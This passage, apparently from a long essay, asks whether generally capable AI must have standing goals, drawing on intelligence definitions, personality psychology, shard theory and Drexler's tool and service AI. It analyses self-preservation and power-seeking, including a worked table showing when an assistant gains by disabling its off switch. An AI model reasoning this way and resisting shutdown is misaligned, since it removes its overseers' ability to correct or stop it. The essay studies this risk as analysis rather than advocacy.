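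The way V adds up rewards gives the opposing reading a better argument. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where resting at the bottom earns a small reward, climbing earns none, and sliding down earns a much larger one. An agent that looks only one step ahead rests forever. Suppose Monday's servers and Tuesday's wedding are parts of one environment. V counts the reward from both days, so an assistant that neglects the wedding to gain more from the servers will sometimes outscore one that does each job properly. In that case, the measure does favor a goal that outlasts the task. Whoever sets the test can instead make the two jobs separate environments. The advantage then disappears, because the agent starts each one with an empty history and carries nothing over.

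### Learning quickly, predicting and steering

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objects to measuring intelligence by performance alone, because enough practice or built-in knowledge can produce skill without much intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much experience it had, and how much the tasks differ from those it has already met. If two learners reach the same skill, but one discovers that moving right earns a reward after a single mistake and the other after forty, Chollet would call the first more intelligent.

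Each task has its own standard of success, and the system doesn't have to supply it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of artificial general intelligence, finds that Chollet's does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals, and that he leaves open whether doing well on prompted tasks is enough. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word. Drexler's report makes a related distinction between learning and competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for being competent. An expert who could no longer form new memories would still be intelligent in the second sense, and neither sense is defined in terms of what the person wants.

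Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the work of predicting and steering. According to *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page of their book's online supplement, good predictors tend to agree because they are predicting the same reality, but good steerers often aim for different outcomes. For example, generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled and try to bring about opposite results. Yudkowsky and Soares call the outcome a steerer aims for a "free parameter", meaning that skill at steering doesn't determine it.

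The definition allows goals to vary in two ways. Each mind might have its own goal, as the generals do, or one mind might take on a new goal with every job. According to a footnote on the same page, one can teach people to drive wherever they hope to go, which fits the second possibility at least as well as the first.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think people could avoid the problem by building a pure predictor. To predict the physical world very well, a system may have to design experiments, and if it finds during one that it needs stronger magnets, it has to change its plan. Even choosing what to think about next is a kind of steering. This is a good reason to expect a strong predictor to pursue goals while it works on a question, but those goals could end once it has finished with that question.

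### What an agent that can reach many goals must know

Legg and Hutter's measure and Chollet's do not specify how an agent works internally. But Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

The assumed environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent sees the whole state. There is no reward function. Instead, the agent is given a goal and chooses its next action based on that goal and the history so far. A goal might be to reach one state and then another, or to complete either of two such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent is also assumed to be competent,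 meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to some other state. Anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can then calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, if an event has a true probability of one half, and an agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent on goals up to 101 steps deep, the estimate of that probability can be off by at most 0.1. Longer goals or a better agent would make the estimate more accurate.

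The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. This is much like asking someone to bet on whether a lever will work more than 30 times in 100, then more than 40, then more than 50. The number at which they switch sides shows roughly how reliable they think the lever is. In tests on a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the average failure rate was low.

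The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents. An agent that is perfect only at goals it can reach with its next action need not have learned the probabilities at all. A follow-up paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings and to settings with randomness that the original proof left out.

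The theorem doesn't require the agent to have a standing goal. Goals are inputs, and the proof depends on changing them. An agent that headed for the same state whatever goal it received would fail the competence assumption unless that state was the one requested. Richens and colleagues also don't assume that the agent's preferences obey any axioms of rationality. In the notation of the 2021 dialogue, the theorem shows that knowledge of R, the results of actions, must carry over from task to task, but it doesn't show the same for S, the scoring of those results.

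The theorem doesn't rule out a standing goal either. An agent might do whatever people ask because it has a standing goal of obeying. Since the theorem allows some failures, an agent could also sacrifice a little success on each task to pursue something else. The theorem establishes only that the agent's behavior encodes a model, not how the agent uses that model or whether it plans with it.

### Being able to achieve goals and having them

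Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals doesn't entail that an intelligent system has goals of its own, just as you can't infer from a locksmith's skill at opening locks which doors she wants open. Anyone who draws that conclusion from the definition without a further premise is begging the question.

A high score on Legg and Hutter's measure is evidence that for every environment there is a goal the agent pursues there. It doesn't follow that the agent pursues the same goal in every environment, which is what a standing goal requires. The mistake is easy to miss because the two claims differ mainly in whether "every environment" or "a goal" comes first.

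Some definitions of intelligence presuppose wants. Stuart Russell's, for example, measures an entity's intelligence by how likely its actions are to get it what it wants, given what it has perceived. An entity that is intelligent in this sense must want something, but that want could be brief. To conclude from this definition that general capability requires wants, one would also have to show that every generally capable system is intelligent in Russell's sense. Drexler's report objects that models of rational agents put intelligence into a "mind-shaped slot" because they began as idealized descriptions of people making decisions. A translation program can translate text very well without anyone needing to say what it wants.

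The charge does not apply to the best-known arguments about AI risk, which include a separate case for goals instead of deriving them from a definition of intelligence. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use "intelligence" to mean capabilities, whatever processes produce them, and leave the claim that machines would pursue ends to a later chapter. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists goal-directedness as a separate premise. The reasons she gives are that goal-directed systems are likely to be useful, that training may produce them unintentionally, and that coherence arguments may imply that somewhat goal-directed systems become more goal-directed.

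People also use definitions to argue that AI will be safe. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* discusses a debate with Russell in which Mitchell, a computer scientist, argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people really mean by incomplete instructions. Even if that's true, a system could understand what people mean without caring about it, and calling that system unintelligent wouldn't make it less capable.

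### Whether the case for AI risk uses two notions of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reconstruct the standard case for existential risk from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both premises are true when read charitably, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

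"Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?" (Müller and Cannon, 2021) argues that the standard argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. In the first premise, that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control, the word means general intelligence, a human-like range of abilities at a higher level. In the second, that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, it means instrumental intelligence, skill at finding the means to a given end. The paper cites Legg and Hutter's definition as an example of the second meaning, and mentions AIXI as a system that cannot revise what it maximizes. If the two premises use the word in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow.

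Müller and Cannon test the argument by using each meaning of intelligence in both premises. If both premises are about general intelligence, orthogonality becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, and a superintelligence should be able to do the same. If both are about instrumental intelligence, it is unclear how the system becomes a threat to humanity. To become dangerous, a chess program would have to look beyond the board and consider its power supply and its opponent's weaknesses. They compare this to the difference between a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out an order, and a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They ask why a system that can widen its view that far would not also question its goal. They imagine a superintelligent Go player that can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some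 things are more important than me winning at Go". They accept that a purely instrumental AI could still do very significant damage.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He argues that a superintelligent Go player could consider whether killing everyone is bad. But if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", the player may correctly reject the idea as false. A machine could also reconsider its goal. If a machine whose goal is to make paperclips considers protecting ecosystems instead, it needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and until it changes its goal, that standard is paperclips. Usually it will keep the goal, because keeping it leads to more paperclips. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as a more powerful AI that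 offers to maintain a huge heap of paperclips if the machine gives up its goal and threatens to destroy every paperclip if it refuses. He treats the matter as less settled if there are objective moral truths.

This is a good answer to Müller and Cannon's question about why a machine might widen its view without changing its goal. It shows how a standing goal could survive reflection, but the machine had the goal before it began to reflect.

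Häggström also discusses a machine that abandons paperclips for something it judges worthier. He says that its goal all along was something like "make paperclips until a worthier goal turns up". One could describe any change of goal this way. The assistant's goal would then be "servers on Monday and the wedding on Tuesday", and it would have a standing goal only because the description includes the timetable. On this reading, the claim that capable systems have standing goals is true, but the claim no longer predicts that the assistant will keep the password.

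If Müller and Cannon are right, general intelligence might make goals both easier to change and more uniform. They include "Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones" among the thoughts the Go player is supposedly unable to have. An assistant that could have this thought might notice that it cares about thrift when it runs servers and about lavishness when it plans weddings, and settle on one of them. Or it might see nothing to reconcile, since the two tasks call for different spending.

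## Humans as general reasoners with situation-specific motives

People can run servers, plan weddings and learn chess, so they are general reasoners, and both sides of the debate cite them as evidence. Soares thinks people acquired wants as part of becoming able to get things done, and expects the same of AI. Turner and Pope, who developed shard theory, think people are capable even though their values are many separate influences, each active in only some situations.

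### Two lessons from the same species

In his 2023 post, Soares argues that humans evolved wants because wanting something makes a creature persist in pursuing it. A creature that keeps trying to get a good meal despite obstacles will eat better than one that wanders off, so natural selection favored this persistence. He expects capable AIs to be persistent in the same way, but thinks they are unlikely to share the details of human emotion.

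Soares's examples involve several different targets. Someone who goes to great trouble over dinner at eight may not think about food at ten. Soares doesn't say whether this dependence on the situation is one of the human details that won't recur or part of how the method works.

The inference is also weaker because human ancestors had wants long before they could reason about unfamiliar domains. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) shows how old goal-directed behavior is with the example of a bacterium that senses food getting scarcer and changes direction until it is heading towards food again. On Soares's behaviorist definition, the bacterium wants food in a very small way. Human evolution therefore can't show whether general reasoning would produce wants in a mind that started with none. Heylighen traces wants to the need to stay alive, which computer programs don't share.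 Soares could answer that training on difficult tasks might do for an AI what hunger did for animals. That may be right, but human evolution gives this claim about training only modest support.

Shard theory instead focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime, as the host of the podcast AXRP described it in a 2023 interview with Pope. Turner and Pope argue that genes can't specify most values directly. For example, the idea of death probably doesn't form at a predictable place in the brain, so genes have no fixed location to link to fear. Instead, they supply simple rewards such as sweetness, and experience builds on these. A baby who enjoys juice learns to grab the pouch, then to move around looking for it, then to work out where it might be. Later, when something activates the juice shard, it steers the child toward plans that lead to juice, while other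 shards steer toward other plans.

A reader of their essay objected that twin studies find a genetic contribution to political attitudes and many biases. A defender replied that mathematical ability is probably heritable too, although genes are unlikely to contain any mathematics. The defender suggested that genes might instead adjust how parts of the brain learn. This reply reasonably answers the objection, but it leaves open how widely a learned value generalizes.

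*Shard theory is it true for humans*, a 2024 review of the theory against psychology and neuroscience, agrees that much human learning depends on context but finds that the theory neglects conscious thought, which can connect experiences from different situations. For example, a person reaching for juice may stop because it is a colleague's lunch, or because of a diet begun weeks earlier. But habits often override conscious plans, as addiction and the need to diet show. In the review's account, local habits guide most behavior and broader plans occasionally interrupt them.

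### How consistent people are

Psychologists have measured consistency of conduct for about a century. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested schoolchildren's honesty by giving them opportunities to cheat. Time's *Cheater Children* described a series of May's tests on 245 pupils at a Manhattan public school. When teachers watched so closely that cheating was almost impossible, 3% of the pupils still cheated. When the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention, the cheaters used the opportunity. *Studies in the organization of character* (Hartshorne, Maller and colleagues, 1930) followed two volumes on particular kinds of behavior and examined how far these tendencies form an integrated whole.

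Psychologists usually measure the consistency of children's honesty by ranking the children in two situations and correlating the rankings. If the order stays nearly the same, the correlation is close to 1, even if every child cheats more when the teacher is out. More cheating in an unwatched room therefore doesn't by itself show that children are inconsistent in this sense.

The correlations were low. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, count Hartshorne and May's work among the results that were "surprisingly discouraging from the start". Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, reports an average correlation between situations of about 0.14 from a similar 1929 study, in which Theodore Newcomb followed 51 boys through 21 situations at a summer camp. Newcomb kept daily records of behavior such as how much each boy talked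 at the table and how much he played alone. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.14 means that a boy in the more outgoing half at the table has only about a 54% chance of being in the more outgoing half in another situation.

Walter Mischel reviewed forty years of such findings in a 1968 book, *Personality and Assessment*, and concluded that researchers had been looking for consistency in the wrong places. Many psychologists read the book as an attack on the whole idea of personality. Seymour Epstein's reply, in 1979, was that behavior on a single occasion is a noisy measurement, and that consistency appears once researchers average over many occasions. An old formula shows how much averaging helps. If the typical correlation between two situations is r, then the correlation between two averages, each taken over k different situations, is

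kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With Newcomb's 0.14, averaging over 10 situations raises the correlation to 0.62, and averaging over 50 raises it to 0.89.

Some people are more sociable or more honest than others on average, but the average doesn't show whether a motive is at work in every situation. An assistant that always hoarded storage when managing servers, and never hoarded when planning weddings, would still have a stable average score for hoarding.

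Mischel and Shoda looked for stable patterns in how a person's behavior varies between situations, which averaging removes. They and their colleagues observed children aged 7 to 13 at a six-week summer camp, for an average of 167 hours per child. They recorded how each child behaved in five situations: when another child teased or provoked them, when another child approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them. They scored each child relative to how the other children behaved in the same situation, so a tendency that nearly everyone shares, such as being angrier when teased than when praised, didn't count as a personal pattern.

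If the remaining variation were noise, a child's pattern in one set of observations would not predict the pattern in another. For the two children the paper uses as illustrations, the correlations between the two sets were 0.89 and 0.49. The first child was far more verbally aggressive than other children when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than average when another child made a friendly approach. Psychologists call this an if-then pattern. These patterns are hard to dismiss as measurement error, though their strength may not be typical because the camp was a treatment program for children with behavior problems.

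### Different conduct, same goal

Shard theory would predict if-then patterns, but a person with a single goal would also show them if he understood that different situations call for different behavior. Mischel imagines someone who is aggressive towards people he has power over and unusually friendly to people who have power over him. A constant desire to get ahead could explain both behaviors.

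The philosopher Rachana Kamtekar makes a similar point, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016). On her reading of Aristotle, virtue requires consistency with a person's own values and plans, so someone who looks erratic to an observer may be acting consistently with them.

The same problem affects a well-known experiment on helping. Participants heard a crash from the next room and a woman crying out in pain. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with 7% of those sitting with a stranger who didn't react. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver think that people in such experiments are confused and afraid of embarrassing themselves. People could have that fear in every situation, even if it affects their behavior only when someone else is there to see them. The difference in helping may therefore reflect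 a general motive rather than compassion that disappears after a trivial change of situation.

Low correlations in conduct are therefore weak evidence for context-bound motivation. Better evidence would be a person who pursues a goal in one context and knows they could easily advance it in another, but has no interest in doing so. The philosopher John Doris (2002), in *Character and Consistency*, mentions the upstanding public servant who is a faithless husband. If the man values keeping his word at work, he has every opportunity to keep it at home. But he might keep his word at work to protect his reputation, and he may expect his affairs to stay secret.

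Asking people how consistent they are doesn't settle the question either. Mischel describes a study of conscientiousness and friendliness at an American college in which students' conduct varied a good deal between types of situation but was stable within each type. How consistent the students thought they were depended on their stability within types and was unrelated to their variation between types. A student who always does the reading for class may feel thoroughly conscientious even if his room is a mess.

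### Whether intelligence goes with consistency

If general capability brings standing goals with it, more intelligent people should be more consistent across situations in what they pursue. Newcomb's correlation can't test this because it describes a whole group and doesn't show whether the more intelligent members differ from the rest. The figures of 0.89 and 0.49 are for individual children, but they measure how stable each child's pattern was between two sets of observations, not how similarly the child behaved across situations. To test the prediction, researchers would need to score each person's consistency across situations and compare those scores with a measure of intelligence.

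The result would also depend on whether the score measured consistency of conduct or of goals. Mischel argues that people adapt better when they can make fine distinctions between situations than when they respond in the same broad way everywhere. If intelligence helps with those distinctions, more intelligent people might vary their conduct more. They might also be better at noticing that a choice at work undermines something they care about at home, and so have more consistent goals. A study that measured only conduct could then find that intelligence reduces consistency, even if it makes people's goals more consistent.

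According to *Shard theory is it true for humans*, teaching through concepts may work better later in life, as the cortex becomes better able to inhibit the brain's reward system. This suggests that some mental development helps people apply a plan across situations. But a very intelligent person can still have little self-control.

### Several values as an advantage

Heylighen argues that context-dependent values are part of what makes evolved minds intelligent. Evolution gave organisms many partly independent mechanisms, such as pain, taste, fear and attachment, for choosing between actions, and different contexts trigger different ones. A person eats without restraint when hungry, but remembers wanting to lose weight when less hungry. Heylighen calls this inconsistency "not a bug, but a feature" because competing values keep any one of them from going to extremes, and a previously weaker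 value can take over when circumstances change, as fear does when a twig cracks. Heylighen thinks that truly intelligent AI agents would have to be similarly flexible, and that an agent with one overriding goal would be confined to a small niche.

The argument for this last claim is that no agent can work through every possibility. In chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, a player would have to consider 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences to find the best one. The real world has far more possibilities than chess. An agent therefore needs a way to pick out what is relevant, and animals use their many values to do this.

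This is a good argument against exhaustive search, but it doesn't rule out a single final goal. Chess programs pursue only winning, and they play better than any human because they have learned which positions are promising and ignore most of the rest. An agent in the wider world would need many more such shortcuts, and different ones in different domains, but it could still use them all for one purpose. Similarly, a person trying to get a job relies on quite different rules of thumb for writing the application and for getting through the interview.

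Heylighen explains how a capable agent could work without a single goal and makes a strong case that humans are such agents. He also accepts that people can consciously choose goals that extend beyond their present situation.

### Careers, causes and revenge

Some of those goals guide what a person does for decades. A man set on revenge might take a job to be near his enemy, befriend the neighbors and save every spare dollar. None of these settings would make anyone else think of revenge. He brings the goal with him, and money he earns in one place is useful in all the others.

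Doris doubts that most people have traits as robust as honesty or courage are supposed to be, but he accepts that long projects require some consistency. He argues that whatever people value, they need to act in line with it to carry out their projects despite obstacles, and that otherwise they will succeed only by luck. This is close to Soares's argument for keeping a target fixed. But Doris's argument supports consistency only where a project is at stake, which may be a small part of a person's life. He gives the example of a scholar who has to be honest and diligent to do her research well, but may be neither in her teaching.

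Career ambition is a more ordinary example than revenge. A nurse who wants to run a hospital ward chooses her courses, her shifts and perhaps her city with that in mind, but she probably doesn't spend her sister's birthday party trying to advance her career. Her ambition might be inactive there, or it might be present but outweighed by her affection for her sister. One test would be for a guest to mention that a good job is about to open up. If she asks about it, as most people in her position surely would, the ambition was available throughout the party, but nothing had given her a reason to act on it.

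Long projects are therefore evidence that not all human motives are local. They are weaker evidence that general capability requires a standing goal, because people take projects up and abandon them, and many capable people have none. The nurse would reason just as well if she gave up her project on the ward.

The variety of human motives offers only limited reassurance. A man set on revenge may be kind to animals, lazy about housework and honest only at work, and all of these traits may depend on his situation. As long as none of them gets in the way, his one lasting goal is enough to give him a use for money and influence wherever he can get them.

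## A general reasoner given a new goal for each task

Several writers have proposed AI systems that would reason as widely as a person but have no standing goals, because someone would give them a new goal for each task. If such a system is possible, general capability doesn't require standing goals. Eric Drexler makes this argument in *The Resource Frame* (2026), a revised version of his essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025).

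### Tools, services and searches

An early version of the proposal appears in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), a critical review of Yudkowsky's organization, which then went by that name. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, compared two kinds of AI in a passage later reposted by a reader as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look again. Tricking her into accepting the first suggestion would not serve any goal of the program.

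Karnofsky described the difference between an agent and a tool as two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximize some parameter P, given a fixed body of data D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool reports A, its probable results, and other actions that score well. The calculation can be as general as anyone likes, and the user chooses P.

Karnofsky acknowledged that this works only if programmers can separate the calculation from whatever comes after it. He thought that nearly all the software of 2012 allowed this, and he suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always would. Neural networks have made the condition harder to meet. A company can stop a network from acting by giving it no software to act through, but it can't look inside the network to determine which parameter it is maximizing, or check that its text plainly reports its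 calculations.

In the model Drexler (2019) proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence*, general capability comes from a large collection of AI services rather than a single general reasoner. The collection is general partly because it includes the service of developing new services. Each service works on a task of limited scope and duration. Drexler's favorite example is machine translation. To translate well, a system needs to know about sports, chemistry and human motives, and Google's system learned to represent meanings in a way that hardly depended on the language. Its goal was still only to translate the sentence it was given, and more intelligence wouldn't have broadened that goal.

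The later essay also applies to single models. It describes current systems as showing *responsive agency*, meaning they apply their intelligence when someone prompts them or gives them a role. Like Heylighen, Drexler traces the drive to survive to evolution. Training instead selects a network's settings for how well they do on tasks, and the network's own survival isn't scored. He compares the result to dairy cattle, which people bred for milk at the expense of their fitness in the wild.

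This is a good answer to anyone who infers from animals that an intelligent system must want to survive. It is less convincing about long tasks. A system that lets itself be interrupted during training will finish fewer tasks, so training may reward avoiding interruption even though nobody intended it to. *The Resource Frame* allows for this possibility, which it calls *contingent agency*. Survival-seeking behavior could come from reinforcement learning, from a design that keeps one goal in place, or from imitating training text written by people who mostly wanted to go on living.

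John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who posts as johnswentworth, was interested in what happens inside a trained network. *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022) starts with pathfinding programs, which accept any start and any destination. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, such a program might first look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento. This is the same kind of problem with a nearer destination, so the program can call itself to solve it. A search that breaks hard problems into subproblems has to accept new targets constantly, because each subproblem has its own target.

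Yudkowsky used subproblems to argue that training will find shared machinery. Wentworth's example suggests that this machinery would also be easy to give a different goal. But a network could still have a fixed top-level goal. It might search for solutions to many different subproblems, all to bring about one outcome that training had built in. Wentworth has proposed that researchers with very good tools for interpreting networks could find that top-level goal and replace it, which would be unnecessary if trained networks always took their goals from the user.

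Some skills also stop being useful when the goal changes. The chess program Stockfish uses shortcuts to judge which positions lead to a win. If its goal were instead to collect as many pawns as possible, most of those shortcuts would be useless, and so would its tables of solved endgames. A general reasoner would have to rely more on knowledge that is useful for many goals, such as which roads are open.

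### When it pays to prevent a shutdown

A system with only a task goal may still have convergent subgoals while it works, as the coffee-fetching robot does. In his 2019 report, Drexler argues that such subgoals arise from goals of indefinite scope and duration, and that pursuing them on a bounded task would waste resources. He is right about any subgoal that would help only after the task ends, but a bounded task can last long enough for some subgoals to be useful.

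Suppose the assistant has a 10-step task, and at each step there is a 2% chance that someone shuts it down and the task fails. Its chance of finishing is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. If it first spends an extra step disabling its off switch, it can be shut down only during that step, so its chance of finishing rises to 98%. An assistant that cared only about finishing the task would therefore disable the switch on any task of more than one step.

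Now suppose the assistant also gives weight to a rule against tampering, and breaking the rule subtracts 0.2 of the task's value. Disabling the switch is then worth 0.98 − 0.2 = 0.78, while leaving it alone is worth 0.82, so the assistant leaves it alone.

| Steps in the task | Value if it leaves the switch alone | Value if it disables the switch and breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
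| 13 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.000000002 | 0.78 |

For a task of n steps, a risk p at each step and a cost c for breaking the rule, disabling the switch pays when

(1 − p) − c > (1 − p)ⁿ.

In this example, tampering becomes worthwhile at 13 steps, and in a 1,000-step task the assistant has almost no chance of finishing without it. The more value the assistant loses by breaking the rule, the longer the task must be before tampering is worthwhile. If that loss is at least 0.98 of the task's value, tampering isn't worthwhile at any length.

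The calculation counts every shutdown as a failure, but some shutdowns might not be failures if the goal were worded differently. If the assistant's goal is to keep the website up for as long as the firm wants, a shutdown the firm orders isn't a failure, and the assistant has a reason to prevent only accidental shutdowns.

A manager can also shorten the horizon by splitting the 1,000-step job into 100 tasks of 10 steps and giving each one to a fresh copy of the assistant that cares only about its own task. Each copy would do better to leave the switch alone. Each attempt succeeds 82% of the time, so if the manager restarts every task that a shutdown interrupts, the whole job takes about 122 attempts on average, a modest increase over the original 100. Because no single shutdown ruins the project, even a copy that cared about all of it would have less to gain from tampering.

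The incentive to resist shutdown therefore depends on how long the task is and on what else counts toward the goal. This is true even if the assistant keeps none of its goals from one task to the next.

### What can outlast the task

Once the servers are running, the assistant has no further reason to be hard to switch off. Commenters on Karnofsky's review, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, argued about a similar case. One worried that an AI built to give accurate answers would make self-fulfilling prophecies and might influence which questions people asked it later. Another replied that the system's entire goal is to answer the current question, so it has no motive to influence the next one. Such a goal removes the motive to influence later questions but not the motive to make self-fulfilling prophecies, because a prophecy that comes true improves the answer to the current question.

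A third reader suggested that separate copies of the system might cooperate to make one another's predictions come true. Drexler thinks designers could prevent this fairly easily by using many different systems, having some criticize the others' answers, and running fixed copies with no memory, so that each decision is a single move made without knowledge of the rest.

Memory is useful, though, and companies will want it. *The Resource Frame* expects systems to keep their skills and knowledge of the world from one job to the next, and argues that this doesn't require a lasting self with an interest in its own survival. For instance, copies of a system can share what each has learned without any one copy lasting. That seems right for knowledge, but a memory can also contain advice. If the assistant noted on Monday that getting administrator access early always helps, it may ask for access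 to the caterer's booking system on Tuesday before it has any use for it, turning what began as a subgoal into a habit.

Some tasks, such as "keep the website running", have no last step and continue until somebody ends them. Drexler believes that practical tasks nearly always have natural limits, but he also describes one without them, in which someone gives a system internet access and the objective of maximizing the flow of money into certain accounts. The system could bet that a price will fall and then crash a power grid to make it fall. The objective came from outside, like any task goal, but because the task never ends, it would have most of the effects of a standing goal.

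The changes an assistant makes in pursuit of a goal can outlast the goal. The off switch the assistant disabled on Monday still doesn't work on Tuesday, and the script it wrote to buy storage whenever the price drops keeps running. The assistant may no longer have any interest in either, but it starts work on the wedding with more power than anyone meant to give it.

The hardest case is a system that doesn't act on its task goal. A user might ask for P while the network scores outcomes by something else it learned in training, perhaps the reward that Christiano suspects such systems want, and pursues P only because the two usually coincide. Drexler treats reward as only a training signal. He cites DeepMind's training of agents on several Atari games, where scores differed so much between games that researchers couldn't add them up as measures of a single good and had to keep adjusting them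 to make them useful for training. But this example doesn't show what a given network has learned to pursue, and someone who sees only good work on every task can't tell whether the network is really pursuing the task goal.

### The pressure to let tools act

The essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools will lose out to agents. Agents are faster, because they don't wait for a person to approve each action. Gwern also thought they would become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and which calculations to spend more time on.

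A system administrator described the first kind of pressure in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. When he needs something done, he first writes a program that answers a question. Once its answers are reliable, he lets it act on them with as little human input as possible. He learned to do this without making a mess only through long experience and many mistakes, and he is still surprised at times.

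Karnofsky anticipated both arguments. A tool could report that it needed more data and why, and its programmers could gradually let it collect some kinds without approval. He thought teams that release agents in a race for power would be ignoring ordinary caution and would ignore any theory of safe goals too, so the remedy was to stop them from launching. He may be right, but he concedes that people will build agents. People have since built them, and METR's measurements show that some can now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day.

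Gwern was right about the direction, but an agent can still have only task goals. The administrator's programs run on their own all night without carrying one job's aims into another. The pressure matters more for the length of tasks. The assistant stays near the top of the table above if a person approves every tenth step, and moves towards the bottom if a company removes that person to save money.

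*The Resource Frame* recommends organizing AI work the way large institutions already organize theirs. Some systems draw up plans, people choose among them with help from other systems that analyze the options, and further systems carry out parts of the chosen plan while monitors watch the results. Each system could be as capable as its builders can make it, as long as its authority and resources stay limited. This arrangement works reasonably well when planning takes longer than human approval, but poorly in high-frequency trading, where waiting for approval would be too slow. Drexler also admits that people could combine services into a unified agent, and that competition might produce one without anybody intending it.

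### Motives that concern actions

In an essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that safe AI doesn't need good long-term goals and, as far as possible, shouldn't have long-term goals of its own. He accepts that extreme optimization for slightly wrong values would leave a world with almost nothing people care about. But he wants systems that follow instructions safely, and for that the most important motives are those that make a system turn down opportunities to go rogue, for example by resisting shutdown or seizing power. Like a person's refusal to steal, these motives concern actions rather than a plan for the world.

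Carlsmith sorts an AI's incentives into four parts: how content it is with its best permitted option, how averse it is to the forbidden ones, how much it fears a failed attempt, and how much it wants the power at stake. In the shutdown example, the first is the 0.82 and the second is the 0.2 penalty for breaking the rule. The assistant has no special fear of failure, because it loses only the task if someone catches it at the switch. Designers could therefore make it safer by raising its aversion or its fear, without improving how it judges websites.

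He thinks this leaves room for error. An image classifier can be reliable enough to use even though it misclassifies doctored pictures that wouldn't fool a person. Similarly, a system with strange motives could be safe if those motives together lead it to refuse in the dangerous situations it actually meets.

Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI that also had some long-term goal might look for the nearest path to power that didn't violate its scruples. Stranger motives are also harder to predict in new situations, and the first serious test may come when a mistake would be irreversible. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares but still calls it extremely dangerous to depend on such motives in systems smarter than people.

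His proposal also needs the system's refusal to tamper to carry over between contexts. This refusal isn't a standing goal, because it concerns what the system does and not an outcome it tries to bring about. But an assistant that left its off switch alone when working in a server room, but was willing to tamper with it when planning a wedding, would be unsafe because its motivation depended on context. Anyone who hopes that a system's goals will stay limited to particular tasks while its constraints apply to all of them needs a reason to expect training to generalize the constraints but not the goals.

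### What the power-seeking theorems assume

Alexander Turner, the co-author of shard theory, had earlier led the best-known mathematical work on convergent subgoals, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Thorstad sets out a simplified version. An agent moves among a finite number of states. A reward function R gives each state a number, and a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its full value, where γ is less than 1. The power of a state s is

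Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the most reward the agent could collect starting from s, and E averages this over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. An agent in a powerful state could do well at many different goals.

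Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options usually have more power, and that actions which keep more options open are usually optimal. "Usually" here means that, for any set of rewards, at least as many of the possible ways to assign them, one to each state, favor the larger set of options as favor the smaller one.

For example, suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or stay on and settle in one of two rooms. The rewards for the three outcomes are 3, 2 and 1, in an unknown order. There are six possible orders, and being off has the highest reward in two of them. An agent patient enough to care only about where it ends up would stay on in the other four. If there were 99 rooms, it would stay on in 99% of the orders.

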